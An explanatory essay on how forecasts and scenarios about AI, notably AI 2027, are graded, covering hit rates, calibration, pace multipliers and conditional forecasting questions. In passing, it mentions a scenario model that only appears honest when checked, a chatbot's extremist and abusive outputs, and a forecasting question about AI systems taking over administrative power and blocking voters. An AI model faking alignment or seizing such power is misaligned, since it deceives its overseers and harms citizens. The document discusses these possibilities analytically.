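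Spicer compared the model's scores with his own only for claims about 2022 and 2023, because the model's knowledge ended in October 2023 and it could not search the web. Its correctness scores, on a scale of 0 to 2, differed from his by an average of 0.75, a gap he calls huge. Its difficulty scores differed by 0.83. By his yearly figures, marking every claim from those two years fully correct would have given an average difference of only 0.47, and marking every claim ambiguous would have given 0.74. The model's correctness scores were thus no closer to his than either constant answer, though his own scores are also a weak standard because they came from an hour of work.

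In an earlier pilot, described in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract predictions from one article by Asimov. The model found between 6 and 17 predictions, depending on the run, despite settings meant to keep the output constant. A newer model, o1, found between 12 and 17. These trials reflect the tools available in early 2025. Spicer expected that web search could reduce the gap in correctness to about 0.2, and by 2026 other graders were leaving most of the research to AI.

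### Several graders for one text

*How did Leo do* (2026), by Jamie Harris, examines *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027, computing clusters worth a trillion dollars and an arms race between the United States and China. Harris had Anthropic's model Claude check the essay's main claims against the evidence available in March 2026, and had Google's Gemini criticise the results twice.

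By this account, Aschenbrenner's clearest miss was his prediction that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The best figure Claude could find was $60 billion. A commenter replied that being off by less than a factor of two was not so bad, especially with the deadline months away. Harris agreed that the rating of 3.5 seemed a bit harsh and softened the wording. Another commenter thought the essay depended above all on the arms race. Harris agreed that the evaluation had underemphasised it and added a section on China.

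A reader of Harris's post then built a scorecard, which he keeps up to date. He first reported three predictions on track, two open and one wrong. The clearest miss he found was Aschenbrenner's claim that open-source models would fade, rather than a claim about revenue, because he judged the best Chinese open-source models to be only three to six months behind the leaders. He wondered whether "wrong" was too strong after a commenter pointed out that Chinese companies might be keeping up by distillation, meaning that they train their models on the outputs of better ones.

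AI 2027 has had several graders too. In *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), posted in April 2026, an AI practitioner in Hamburg with no connection to the scenario's authors sorts 53 of its claims into six groups:

| Status | Claims |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

He counts the first three groups as successes, which gives 27 of the 53 claims, or 51%. If only confirmed claims count, the figure is 26%. Among the 31 claims he classes as confirmed, ahead, on track or behind, 87% are successes. Some of those successes have yet to happen, because "on track" means the grader expects the claim to come true. None of the six groups is for failed claims. The worst rating is "behind", which he gives to only four claims, although he also writes that most of the capability predictions are running late.

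The tracker's author also treats early events differently from late ones. In the scenario, an AI system becomes able to find serious software flaws in early 2027. About a year before that, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of them. The author presents this as a sign that risks are arriving ahead of schedule, but the scenario's date is as far off as it would be if the event had come a year late.

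His system gives each claim its own page, with the evidence for and against it, links to primary sources and a note of what would change the verdict. A reader who disagrees can therefore find the exact claim in dispute, which is much harder with a single overall percentage. AI agents collect the evidence every week, and he approves each change of status himself.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), by another grader, was more generous, judging that every prediction for August 2025 had been "essentially realized" by the end of September. But AI 2027 had predicted that by mid-2025 the best model would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which the scenario's own authors compare its pace with that of events, reports that the best actual score was 74.5% at that point and 81% at the end of the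 year.

### Predictions written to be graded

Many of these disputes arise because the author never meant the text for grading. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, shows how much careful wording can help. Since 2018, each edition has ended with up to ten predictions for the following year, most of which name an event, a threshold or a deadline. The next edition leaves the wording unchanged, marks each prediction as a hit, a partial or a miss, and gives a reason. By 2026 the report had graded 69 predictions: 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only hits count and 57% with half credit for partials.

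The treatment of partials thus changes the total by nine points, less than the nineteen points between the lowest and highest figures for Kokotajlo. But it has a larger effect on the ten predictions from 2025, of which two were hits, five were partials and three were misses. The year's score is 20% if partials count as misses and 45% if they count as half. The authors also grade their own predictions and advise readers to be suspicious of the partials.

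They are strict about deadlines. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, and it remained a miss even though chips had become central to American export controls by 2022. Under the tracker's categories, the prediction could have moved from "behind" to "confirmed".

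People could still disagree about whether some of the newer predictions came true. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a prediction that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents, which anyone can check. It also includes a prediction that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, but it does not specify which agent, who measures the failures, or how new the tasks must be.

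The authors did better on the technology and the companies that build it than on deals and governments. Similarly, Spicer thought Kokotajlo's technical claims were generally more accurate than those about society. The AI 2027 tracker shows the opposite pattern, with capabilities arriving later than predicted and claims about security and governance doing well. AI 2027 may have been better on those subjects, but the pattern may also partly reflect how easy each kind of claim is to satisfy. A score of 74.5% plainly falls short of a predicted 85%, while many different events could count as growing ties between the Pentagon and an AI company.

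### Hit rates and calibration

All of these figures are hit rates, and they can't show whether an author was calibrated because the graders had no probabilities to compare with the outcomes. Karnofsky discusses a 2002 review that judged about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* to be accurate. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser considers the two men grossly overconfident, but only because he interprets them as 90% to 95% sure. If they had meant each forecast to have a 45% chance, the same record would be perfectly calibrated. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were often overconfident. He sees this as separate from whether they could make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of success, so he did not ask Arb to estimate how sure the three writers had been.

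Suppose Anna and Ben each publish a scenario with 100 claims, and 60 of each author's claims come true. Both privately record how likely they think each claim is. Anna is 90% sure of half her claims. For each of the others, she picks the most likely of several possible developments, which she gives only a 30% chance. Ben is 95% sure of each of his claims.

| | Claims | Stated probability | Came true | Average Brier score |
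|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, surer claims | 50 | 90% | 45 (90%) | 0.09 |
| Anna, less sure claims | 50 | 30% | 15 (30%) | 0.21 |
| Anna, all claims | 100 | | 60 (60%) | 0.15 |
| Ben, all claims | 100 | 95% | 60 (60%) | 0.36 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated and can tell her stronger claims from her weaker ones. Ben is badly overconfident and would have scored better, at 0.25, by answering 50% every time. If they publish only their stories, a grader will give both a hit rate of 60%. A ministry that relied on one of Anna's surer claims would be right nine times in ten, but it would not know which claims those were.

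Kokotajlo's 54% can be interpreted in the same ways. A scenario writer who picks the most likely development at each point may believe that many of her choices are less than 50% likely, so a hit rate well below one half does not necessarily mean she was overconfident. A high hit rate would not prove good calibration either, since someone who gets 80% right may have been certain of every claim.

Difficulty ratings estimate how far a claim departed from what informed people expected at the time, so they cannot replace the author's own probabilities, which are needed to measure calibration. Spicer considers the Brier score inappropriate for predictions of this kind. To use it on the claims for 2022 to 2024, he would need the probabilities that Kokotajlo would have given in 2021, and Kokotajlo could now give them only with knowledge of the outcomes.

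## How AI 2027 was graded by its pace

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors graded AI 2027 by estimating how fast events were moving along the course it described, rather than by counting hits and misses. If a claim comes true three months late, a strict grader marks it wrong, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors take it as a sign that the world is running somewhat behind the scenario.

### A best guess set in the most likely year

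AI 2027 claims more than the British government's scenario sets do. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, calls its story a "best guess" and states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." The team wanted predictions concrete enough for people to work out years later who had been right. In *About Us*, the project offers to bet against anyone who disagrees with a forecast. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team also wrote the scenario because they knew of no good ones that tried to play events all the way through.

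AI 2027 has two endings and presents itself as one of many possible futures. It describes the part up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest. It treats April 2027, when its tabletop exercise begins, as the last point where the story is close to a robust prediction.

The title misled many readers into thinking that the authors expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2027. That was Kokotajlo's modal year, the single year he thought most likely. His median, the date by which he gave AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, was later. With invented numbers, the difference looks like this:

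| AGI arrives | Probability | Probability by the end of that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 22% | 32% |
| 2028 | 20% | 52% |
| 2029 | 12% | 64% |
| Later or never | 36% | 100% |

This forecaster's modal year for AGI is 2027 and her median is 2028. She can call 2027 the most likely year and still think AGI is about twice as likely as not to arrive later. Her median is later than her mode because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but only a year or two before it.

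Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when work on the scenario began and 2028 by publication. The team kept 2027 because it was still his mode and because, as *Introducing AI 2027* says, changing it would have been annoying. Lifland's median was 2031.

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), in which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead responded to newspaper coverage of their forecasts. The *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared the modal year of 2027 with the output of the project's new forecasting model, and reported the gap as Kokotajlo's change of mind. But the model's default output used Lifland's median estimates as inputs, so the newspapers had compared a mode with a result based on medians, and attributed Lifland's views to Kokotajlo. The three accept some of the blame because they hadn't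 reported their medians prominently. Compared like for like, their forecasts still moved considerably later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035.

### Dividing scenario time by real time

To grade a quantity such as a company's revenue, the authors take its present value and look up when the scenario reached that value. Both times run from the scenario's publication:

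pace multiplier = time the scenario took to reach today's level ÷ time reality took

Suppose the leading company earns $15 billion a year eight months after publication, a figure the scenario gave for month five. The multiplier is 5 ÷ 8 = 0.63. A multiplier of 1 would mean events were keeping pace with the scenario, and a multiplier of 2 would mean they were moving twice as fast.

The multiplier can also be used to adjust the dates of the scenario's remaining events. If the pace stays at 0.63, an event the scenario places in month 21 should happen in about month 34.

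### The 2026 results

The AI Futures Project published its first grading in February 2026, using data up to the end of 2025. It estimated that, overall, progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. To get this estimate, it grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. Without the grouping, the 15 predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

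The two methods give different results because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, most of which was growing on schedule. If those seven had a multiplier of 1 and the other eight, two in each of four categories, had a multiplier of 0.5, the mean of the predictions would be 0.73 and the mean of the five categories would be 0.60. The authors prefer the lower figure because they are less uncertain about how much computing power there will be than about what AI can do with it, and because they can track capabilities directly.

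That is a good reason, and the lower figure is also less flattering to the scenario. But the choice affects the projected dates. AI 2027 has AI taking over programming at about the start of 2027. That moves to around May 2027 at 84% of the scenario's pace, and to April 2028 at 58%. If the weights had been fixed when the scenario was published, nobody could suspect that they were chosen with the results in view.

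Progress varied widely between measures. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell short of the prediction, and OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the scenario's leading company reached that value. OpenAI's annualised revenue, about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. For one measure, the authors had to decide which prediction to grade against. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled person. Progress on this measure ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. The first figure is a better test of their model, but readers in 2025 had only the published curve.

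The overall estimate rose to about 75% in July 2026. In August, the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging, and used 75% to project future dates. These figures are not directly comparable with February's, because the project had dropped the oldest predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. This removed one of the clearest shortfalls, on SWE-bench Verified, but also several predictions about computing power that had done well.

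Whether 65% is a poor result depends on what it is compared with. The scenario has AI passing the human level in mid-2027, two and a quarter years after publication. If "2028" means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's own median was three and a quarter years away, which corresponds to a multiplier of

2.25 ÷ 3.25 = 0.69

For Lifland's median of 2031, the figure is 0.36. These figures are rough because they assume a steady pace, and either man may have expected events to keep up with the scenario at first and fall behind later. Still, a pace of 65% is slower than the scenario, about what Kokotajlo's median implies, and faster than Lifland's implies. The grading measures how far events have departed from the scenario, which was faster than its authors expected events to move.

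### Slower progress or a fixed delay

The multiplier assumes that a late scenario is a slow one. But reality may also have started further back than the authors thought and then moved at the predicted speed. If it stays exactly three months behind the scenario, the multiplier changes as follows:

| Months since publication | Month the scenario had reached this level | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
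| 9 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 13 | 0.81 |
| 24 | 21 | 0.88 |

With a constant delay of about three months, the multiplier rises even though progress has not accelerated. It is close to the authors' 65% at nine months, the end of 2025, and in the middle of their 70–90% at sixteen months, the end of July 2026. A constant delay would therefore explain the improvement just as well as faster progress would. *Checking in on AI-2027*, the generous assessment from autumn 2025, put the delay at about one month. That would be a multiplier of 0.83 some six months after publication, so the outside grader's estimate of the delay differed from the authors' by only about two months.

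The scenario reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, around the end of 2027. A fixed three-month delay would move that date to spring 2028, while steady progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would move it to the end of 2028.

The clearest case of a wrong starting point is "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. The authors wrote the scenario before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. After the trial, the authors lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their old one for the start of the scenario. By the formula, hardly any scenario time had passed, so the multiplier was very low, although they believe uplift rose considerably during the year. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's grading, they call this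 score "arguably" too harsh.

Uplift matters more than the other measures because the whole second half of AI 2027 depends on it, but it is among the hardest to observe. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast. He treated the figure of 1.04 times from a later METR study as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff had reported an average of four times. Because these estimates differ so much, the multiplier for uplift depends mostly on which one the grader accepts.

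### What a stretch factor cannot test

A scenario can be right about the speed of progress but wrong about its causes. AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends, while those for 2027 depend on AI improving itself faster and faster. The unofficial wiki page *ai 2027* quotes a caution from Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander's blog, that success with the early predictions isn't necessarily much evidence about the later ones. Someone who expected the trends to continue but rejected the theory of self-improvement would have made much the same predictions for 2025 and received much the same multiplier.

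AI 2027's theory may be hard to test even in 2027, because almost any pace of progress would fit it. AI 2027 depicts AI improving that year from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything. It says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so it could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

The method also treats an event that hasn't happened as late. In AI 2027's chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese leadership starts to merge the country's AI research into one state-led effort. In August 2026, the authors called this section more of a miss, since they would probably have heard if it had happened. At their working pace of 75%, mid-2026 in the scenario corresponds to December 2026 in reality, so they could have called the prediction undecided. They were stricter than their method required, but another author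 could use the slower pace to excuse the same failure for months.

Claims about alignment, meaning whether an AI system has the goals its developers intended, are especially hard to grade. In the scenario, researchers can't tell whether their model is committed to honesty or has only learned to appear honest when someone checks. A grader in 2026 has the same difficulty, and has no scale for judging which month of the scenario reality has reached. AI 2027 did make one related claim that could be checked, that AI systems in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The scenario had excluded behaviour that users provoke, and since Grok's was partly provoked, the authors left the verdict open.

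Readers disputed other qualitative grades. In the scenario, companies update their models "frequently", and one commenter pointed out that the word had never been defined. Another objected to the verdict that AI's ability to help make biological weapons was on track. That verdict was based on OpenAI and Anthropic having raised their risk levels, and he replied that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for the higher level. The 65% figure covers only numerical predictions, so these judgements do not affect it.

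### Grading as a way to update forecasts

The authors write a detailed scenario, wait, and then check whether events are roughly on track or veering off. If events are on track, they adjust their expectations for the rest of the scenario by the observed pace. They treat the result as one more input to their forecasts and don't present the multiplier as a measure of calibration.

This is a fairly convincing defence against the charge that the authors are marking their own work. Forecasters who want to improve have to compare their expectations with events, and the authors publish a spreadsheet that lets others redo the calculation. They also used judgment when applying the stretch. In February 2026, a pace of 65% put the rise from automated programming to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, but they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing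 power and research staff to grow more slowly.

In his August update, Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier because of the grading. AI would take over programming in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. He noted that three other methods gave similar dates. This agreement is less impressive because the same small team chose the inputs to all of these methods, and its members acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their views.

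The third step is the weak point, because the graders calculate a multiplier only after deciding that events are roughly on track, and they give no rule for deciding when a scenario has gone off track. Events can therefore fall further and further behind schedule without the scenario as a whole ever being graded as wrong.

### The AI Digest survey

A survey of forecasts for the same year, 2025, reflected a similar outlook and asked questions that could be scored. AI Digest, a website that Lifland co-founded, asked 421 people to forecast benchmark results, risk levels, revenue and public concern. Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project analysed the answers together. Most respondents came through AI Digest's own channels, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

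Respondents gave a best estimate for each quantity and could add a range they were 80% sure would contain the true value. Depending on the question, 111 to 149 people gave a usable range.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
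| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technological advancement as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

(Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3%, so the share in that row may refer to the older figure.)

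The last column gives information that a pace multiplier cannot. AI 2027 and the survey both overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score, but 87% of the survey respondents' ranges included the true score. Only 58% of their revenue ranges included the true figure. AI 2027 gave no range for its SWE-bench prediction, so nobody can tell whether the result should have surprised its authors.

Across all seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. This is weak evidence of good calibration, because the roughly 900 ranges refer to only seven outcomes, several of them related. The people who gave ranges may also have been more careful than those who didn't.

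The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in each of four areas. The median answers were 60% for computer security, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised the level in all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A grader who checked only whether each median was above 50% would have marked two of the three correct. The fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

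Because everyone answered the same questions, Epoch AI could also compare people with different outlooks, which is not possible when a scenario is graded only against its own predictions. On the benchmarks, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, and the small difference could easily have been due to chance. A year of benchmark scores therefore provided little evidence of which group is right about the 2030s.

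Fixed questions also prevent forecasters from choosing a better measure afterwards. The August grading of AI 2027 found the biggest error in its prediction of public attention to AI. It suggested that a different measure might have been better, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier even though the survey used showed no change. That may be right. AI Digest's respondents could have made the same complaint, but their forecast of 2% still counted as too high.

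## Turning scenarios into forecasting questions

Epoch AI could score the AI Digest survey because its questions were fixed in advance. Readers can do much the same with a scenario that its author never meant as a forecast, by writing separate questions about events like those it describes and scoring the answers. Each question concerns one event, usually within a year or two, whereas LEAP's panel has to judge whole scenarios.

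### Clusters of short-term questions

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, recommended that American policymakers combine scenarios with forecasts. They think scenarios give too wide a view of the future and forecasts too narrow a one. Their example is a RAND study with four scenarios of China in 2050: Triumphant, Ascendant, Stagnant and Imploding. These cover rise, fall and most things in between, so an official who has read them still doesn't know what to prepare for. A forecaster can't tell her whether China will threaten American interests either, because nobody can define a threat or an interest precisely enough. Scoblic and Tetlock want every question to pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. For example, "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes the test, but "Will I fall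 in love?" doesn't.

They therefore propose clusters of short-term questions whose answers would indicate which scenario is emerging. For Triumphant China, they suggest asking whether China would control the island of Itu Aba, which Taiwan holds, on 31 December 2020; whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023; and when its global television network would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. If skilled forecasters raised their estimate of the chance of a takeover of the island from 10% to 20%, the US Navy would learn something useful immediately. If every forecast in the cluster moved in the same direction, Washington might reconsider its strategy. Since the 1960s, intelligence agencies have watched for warning signs such as large troop manoeuvres, but a forecast can change before any such sign appears.

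The journal *Foresight* reprinted the article in 2021 with six commentaries. Tetlock and Scoblic's reply, *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021), reports that several commentators doubted that the two approaches fit together, because analysts can quantify risk but perhaps not deep uncertainty. This objection has little force against a question about who controls an island on a fixed date, but more against any judgment of how much the answer reveals about 2050, since nobody can describe that future completely.

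### From one scenario to three questions

In 2026, RAND and Metaculus turned the idea into a procedure, which they call Integrated Strategic Forecasting. Project managers, subject experts, forecasters and the officials who will use the results share the work. The ministry that is planning an AI inspectorate could go through the five steps like this:

1. It defines the issue, the period and the users. Here the issue is the size of the inspectorate, and the period runs to 2032.
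2. A team writes scenarios in the usual way, breaks them down into drivers, subdrivers and signals, and turns the signals into questions that someone can resolve. It keeps the questions whose answers would teach it most.
3. The team arranges the questions on a map that connects each one to its signal and driver.
4. Forecasters answer the questions, give their reasons and update both. The team feeds this back into the scenarios, and reconsiders them when a question resolves in a surprising way or contradicts a key assumption.
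5. The team briefs ministers on the revised scenarios and starts again, in time with the ministry's planning cycle.

Take the storyline in which a leak in spring 2029 gives dozens of small firms a leading model while each government inspects alone. One driver is the number of capable developers, with leaks and cheaper training as its subdrivers. The other is cooperation between governments, and one of its subdrivers is whether they trust each other's inspections. Signals of movement towards this future could include a stolen model, a growing number of large training runs, and the absence of any inspection agreement. The team might turn them into these questions, all for 31 December 2027:

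| Question | Resolution criteria |
|---|---|
| Will outsiders have obtained the full weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations? | Yes if, by 31 January 2028, the developer or a national cybersecurity agency confirms in writing that this happened during 2027. Epoch AI's public database decides the number of operations. Deliberate releases and partial copies don't count. |
| Will at least fifteen organisations each have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations? | Epoch AI's database on 31 January 2028 decides, by its central estimates. A company and its subsidiaries count as one organisation, and a joint venture belongs to its largest shareholder. If the database has closed, the last public copy from 2027 decides. |
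| Will two governments have agreed to accept each other's inspections of advanced AI? | Yes if a signed text, in force on that date, obliges each to accept the other's findings in place of its own. Statements of intent don't count. Three outside lawyers, named in advance, settle doubtful cases by majority. |

Making the first question precise also made it narrower. The inspectorate would have to deal with any leak that spreads a leading model, but the question covers only a leak that somebody admits. If a developer hides a theft, the scorer will resolve the question as "no", so a forecaster who suspected the theft should still have given a low probability if she expected a cover-up.

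### Choosing questions by what they would reveal

A team can easily write a hundred such questions, and forecasters have limited time. Integrated Strategic Forecasting filters them by their value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to improve her forecast of the thing she ultimately cares about. With the Brier score, it can be calculated as

P(C) × [P(U, given C) − P(U)]² + P(not C) × [P(U, given not C) − P(U)]²

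where C is the short-term event and U is the ultimate one. The most that any answer could be worth is P(U) × [1 − P(U)], the value of learning U itself. For the ministry, let U be the bottom right-hand corner of its grid: at the end of 2032, thirty or more organisations can build the strongest systems and no treaty on joint inspections is in force. Suppose it gives this a probability of 30%. With invented numbers for the three questions:

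| Event by the end of 2027 | Probability | U if it happens | U if it doesn't | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed leak | 5% | 60% | 28% | 2.3% |
| Fifteen organisations | 50% | 42% | 18% | 6.9% |
| Inspection agreement | 5% | 10% | 31% | 1.0% |

The leak would double the probability of U, but it is so unlikely that the ministry learns less from asking about it than from counting training runs. Even counting training runs removes only 7% of the uncertainty about 2032.

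The Forecasting Research Institute tried this approach on a much harder subject. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. They then named events that would shift this estimate considerably and that they thought were at least 10% likely, sometimes conditional on an earlier event. These branching sequences of events are the "trees" in the title. The researchers turned the events into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how their view of the risk would change if it did or did not happen.

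The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, and nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. One of the most informative questions for 2030 was about AI systems taking over administrative power. It would resolve positively if, for example, AI systems prevented at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. This question had 3.55% of the maximum value, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

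These figures measure how much eight people expected to learn. Whether they would be right to change their minds by that much depends on what happens by 2100. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether the forecasters update as they said they would, which would test how well they can predict their own changes of mind.

The ranking also depends on who is asked. The superforecasters, who were fairly sceptical of the risk, preferred questions about concrete harm, while the more worried experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and alignment. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a similar split in another of the Institute's projects, where the sceptics would change their minds mainly after demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. A ministry that selects questions by value of information has to decide whose beliefs to use, and it should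 probably include some questions from each group.

### When the signals are right and the scenario is wrong

Suppose a forecaster gives a 95% chance that fifteen organisations will pass the threshold by the end of 2027, and they do. She gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0025. The ministry's probability for U rises from 30% to 42%, but it would have risen just as much if she had said 5% and scored 0.90. The size of the rise depends on how much more often the event happens on the way to U than on the way to other futures. The numbers in the table imply that fifteen organisations would pass the threshold in 70% of the cases that lead to U and in 41% of the rest. Her score doesn't test those two figures, which came from the workshop.

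The questions about China show that a correct answer may provide little evidence about the longer term. Taiwan still held Itu Aba at the end of 2020, and China's official growth rate for 2023 was 5.2%, so neither event in the questions occurred. Anyone who had called both unlikely scored well. But few people had expected either event, so their absence gave little reason to change one's view of 2050, and a country that grows by 5% a year may still become dominant.

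Scoblic and Tetlock acknowledge that people who have imagined a scenario tend to see signs of it everywhere. In a study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s, diplomats were also often bad at judging the historical importance of current events. Scoblic and Tetlock reply that precise questions leave no room for reinterpretation, and that a varied cluster of questions prevents anyone from relying too much on one sign. Both points are sound, but they also want analysts to choose questions for their diagnostic value, which requires the same judgement that the diplomats often got wrong.

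Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI because it has not arrived. The researchers, who checked and revised a draft written by language models, warn that a forecaster who is well calibrated on whether an AI system will pass 90% on a given test by 2025 may be poorly calibrated on when machines will match people in general. They also rate the "robustness" of various signals, giving high marks to trends in computing power and investment and low marks to specific dates. These ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they predict a date.

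Sarma and colleagues conclude that planners should use forecasts to structure scenarios and prepare for several futures. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) similarly advise intelligence analysts to add forecasting to scenario planning rather than replace scenario planning with it. Neither recommendation requires the link between signal and scenario to be correct, but an official who moves money because a signal has appeared relies on that link.

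The ministry can at least test the link in shorter steps. It could ask its forecasters how likely it is that there will be twenty organisations by the end of 2028 if there are fifteen by the end of 2027, and how likely it is if there are not. By 2029, well before 2032, it would know whether they understood that part of the path.

### Scoring a forecast that has a condition

A scorer can use a conditional forecast only if the condition occurs. Suppose a forecaster tells a ministry that the chance of a serious AI incident next year is 10% if parliament passes a licensing law and 30% if it doesn't. Parliament passes the law and there is no incident. The first forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01, but the second gets no score, so the 20-point difference, which is what the ministry wanted to know, remains untested. A colleague who had said 10% in both cases, because she thinks the law would make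 no difference, would get the same score.

Asking more questions partly helps. If the forecaster answers such pairs for a hundred bills, a scorer can check the calibration of her "if it passes" forecasts on the bills that pass and of her "if it fails" forecasts on the bills that fail. But one of the two forecasts for each bill still goes unscored.

Forecasters also have an incentive to misreport conditional forecasts when their answers influence the decision. Suppose the ministry will introduce the law only if the forecasts show that it would reduce the chance of an incident by at least 20 percentage points. A forecaster believes the chance is 10% with the law and 20% without it. If she says so, there will be no law, and her expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 (lower is better). If she claims 30% for the case without a law, the law passes, nobody scores the false figure, and her expected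 score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The ministry can avoid this by not telling forecasters how it will use their answers, or by sometimes deciding at random, so that either forecast may be scored.

The conditional trees study shows how long scoring can take. Metaculus's series *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast the question about human collapse and four of the most informative indicators, both separately and as conditional pairs. The series runs until 2100, and after such a collapse there would probably be nobody left to score the forecasts.

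### Why the difference is not the law's effect

Even if both forecasts are perfectly accurate, the law may not reduce the risk by 20 points. It may do nothing. Suppose there is an even chance that the public is worried about AI. A worried public makes parliament 90% likely to pass the law, and it also makes companies careful, so that the chance of an incident is 7.5% with or without a law. If the public is indifferent, the law has a 10% chance of passing and an incident a 32.5% chance, again with or without it. Then:

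- incident, if the law passes: 0.9 × 7.5% + 0.1 × 32.5% = 10%
- incident, if it fails: 0.1 × 7.5% + 0.9 × 32.5% = 30%

Both answers are correct, because the law passing is evidence that the public is worried and companies are careful. But a minister who pushed the law through against an indifferent public would leave the risk at 32.5%. A useful law can also appear to increase risk, because parliaments often legislate when they see danger coming, and more incidents than usual might follow.

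Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions because an official can't tell from a 20% chance alone whether she can change it. She needs to know what her action would cause, and a conditional forecast shows that only if nothing else affects both the decision and the outcome. One remedy is to narrow the conditions, for example by asking for the risk if a law passes by one vote and the risk if it fails by one vote, since those two worlds are otherwise nearly alike. But close votes are rare, so neither forecast is likely to be scored.

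### Forecasts conditional on test results

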